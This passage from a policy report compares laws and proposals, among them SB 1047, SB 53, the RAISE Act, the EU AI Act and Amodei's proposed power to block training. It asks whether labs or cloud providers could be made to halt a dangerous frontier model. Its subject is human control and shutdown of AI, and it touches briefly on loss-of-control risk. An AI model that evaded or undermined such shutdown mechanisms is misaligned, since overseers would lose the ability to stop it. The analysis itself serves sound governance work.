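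Cloud providers have become more important to American export controls, but only part of what Heim and colleagues proposed has happened. The new rule concerns who may use the chips, so a provider that discovered an American lab training a dangerous model would still have to rely mainly on its contract to cut the lab off.

### Who must be able to stop what

The table compares the main laws and proposals. "Lab" here includes any company that develops a large enough model, including Google.

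| Measure | What it asks of the lab | What it asks of the cloud provider | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Be able to shut down training and every copy it controls | Identify customers able to train very large models; be able to shut down the machines they use | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents; no shutdown duty | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
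| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Nothing | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if the European Commission requires it | Nothing merely for renting out computers | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 |
| US customer-identification rule | Nothing | Identify foreign customers and report some training runs | Proposed in January 2024; apparently never made final |
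| Cloud Security Act | Nothing | May report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | Nothing specific to developing models | Follow export controls on remote use of advanced chips | Issued in November 2026 |

SB 1047 came closest to requiring both the lab and the cloud company to be able to halt a model. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a lab would have needed a way to shut it down promptly. The bill also covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 25,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the type of arithmetic. If a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and be able to switch off the machines the customer was using.

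The bill would have forbidden a lab to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A cluster operator able to stop a customer's model would have had no matching duty to decide when that model was too dangerous. The lab's shutdown duty would also have excluded copies beyond its control, such as weights that strangers had downloaded.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large labs to explain publicly how they manage serious risks. The New York legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden some releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Under either law, the state might learn about a dangerous model from the lab's own incident report,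 but neither law lets it order the lab or its cloud provider to switch the model off.

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

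In the Act, a model's "provider" is its developer, so the Commission would address a recall of Claude to Anthropic, even if AWS was running the copy. Anthropic would then have to get AWS to withdraw it, and the outcome would depend on a contract that neither company has published. The recall power covers models on the European market, so it gives the Commission no clear way to stop a training run in Texas.

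### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving the US government a much broader power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers unachievable and undesirable.

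Under this plan, the government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine models for risks involving biology, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Labs would also assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally.

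A new and much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule. It also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could put the public at risk. He also argues that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

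David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape its rules to suit themselves. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that a large lab with one family of models can afford but a business that makes many small custom models cannot.

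The strength of this objection depends on which models the law would cover. A threshold that caught only the most expensive training runs would spare most small companies, and a power to block training would affect labs like Anthropic most. But thresholds can come down over time. VandeHei and Allen also point out that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and change, so there will be pressure to include them. If Congress included them, Sacks would have a stronger case.

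Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different complaint about Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. Karpf supports regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the leading company. The November outline partly addresses this objection, since the government could overrule Anthropic too. But Anthropic would still have an advantage if it helped write tests that its own models already passed.

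Congress has not acted on either essay. The Democrats will control both houses from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### Whether the power would bind the lab or the cloud provider

Amodei's principles are about companies that develop frontier models. The passages Stanton quotes on blocking a release or a training run do not mention the companies that supply the computers. Some American cloud providers are also frontier labs, so an order addressed only to labs would reach those providers but not the others.

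One order to Google would be enough. An order to Anthropic or OpenAI would cover every copy that the lab operates, but it would not directly cover the copies that AWS, Google or Microsoft run for their own customers. The order might compel the lab to ask these partners to stop, but their contracts might allow them to refuse.

An order addressed only to cloud providers could reach copies that the lab does not operate, and could stop a training run even if the lab refused to cooperate. But the lab would still have its weights and could take them to a supplier the order didn't cover, perhaps abroad. A provider might also have to switch off a lab's harmless models along with the dangerous one, because it can't always tell which machines are running which.

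A law that covered both labs and cloud companies would avoid these gaps. The government could order the lab to halt the model and send the same order to every known host. The lab would identify the copies, and each host would confirm that it had stopped them. If the lab refused to help, the hosts would switch off the machines. For this to work, labs would have to keep a current list of who holds their weights and where, which none of the laws in the table clearly requires.

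### Whether cloud providers should have a legal duty

The main argument for a duty is that very few companies own enough computers to train or run a frontier model for millions of people. A regulator can keep in touch with a dozen cloud providers more easily than with every business that uses AI. Providers can also act quickly. AWS took down a network with 15 million accounts within two days of warning it.

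A legal duty requiring all of a lab's suppliers to cut it off at the same time would also solve a problem that contracts cannot, because no supplier could profit by continuing to serve the lab after the others stopped. And a cloud provider could not give up this duty in exchange for a larger contract, as it might give up a contractual right to cut the lab off.

A serious objection to requiring cloud providers to detect dangerous models is that they have poor information about what their customers do. Microsoft sold services to Unit 8200 but learned from journalists how the unit was using them. A provider that respects its customers' privacy usually knows how much computing they use but not what they use it for, and confidential computing will leave it knowing even less. The requirement would push providers to read more of their customers' data, and they might still miss dangerous models.

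Providers also have commercial reasons to misuse such a duty. Any provider with its own models could cite a safety concern to delay a rival or take back scarce chips. SpaceX, for example, might do so under the right to reclaim compute that Musk says it has. A provider could also ignore a danger because the customer brings in billions of dollars a year.

Governments could also abuse the duty. Officials angry with a lab could ask its suppliers to cut it off, and the suppliers might comply without checking whether the request was lawful. This worry is realistic because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over contract terms. Strict rules in one country may also send customers to another, and Heim and colleagues think their scheme would need many governments to take part.

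These objections are stronger against a law that requires cloud providers to judge models themselves than against a duty to carry out a specific order from a public body with its own technical experts. Under such a duty, a provider would not need to understand a model to switch it off, and it could not start the process to hurt a competitor. It would need legal protection when it obeyed in good faith, so that it did not have to choose between a fine for refusing and a lawsuit from its customer for complying.

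The risk of political abuse would remain. Congress could reduce it by requiring the government to give written reasons, limit each order to a named model, and defend the order at a court hearing within days. In an emergency, the hearing would have to come after the shutdown. A mistaken order would then cost the lab several days of revenue, and Congress could decide in advance whether the government should reimburse the lab.
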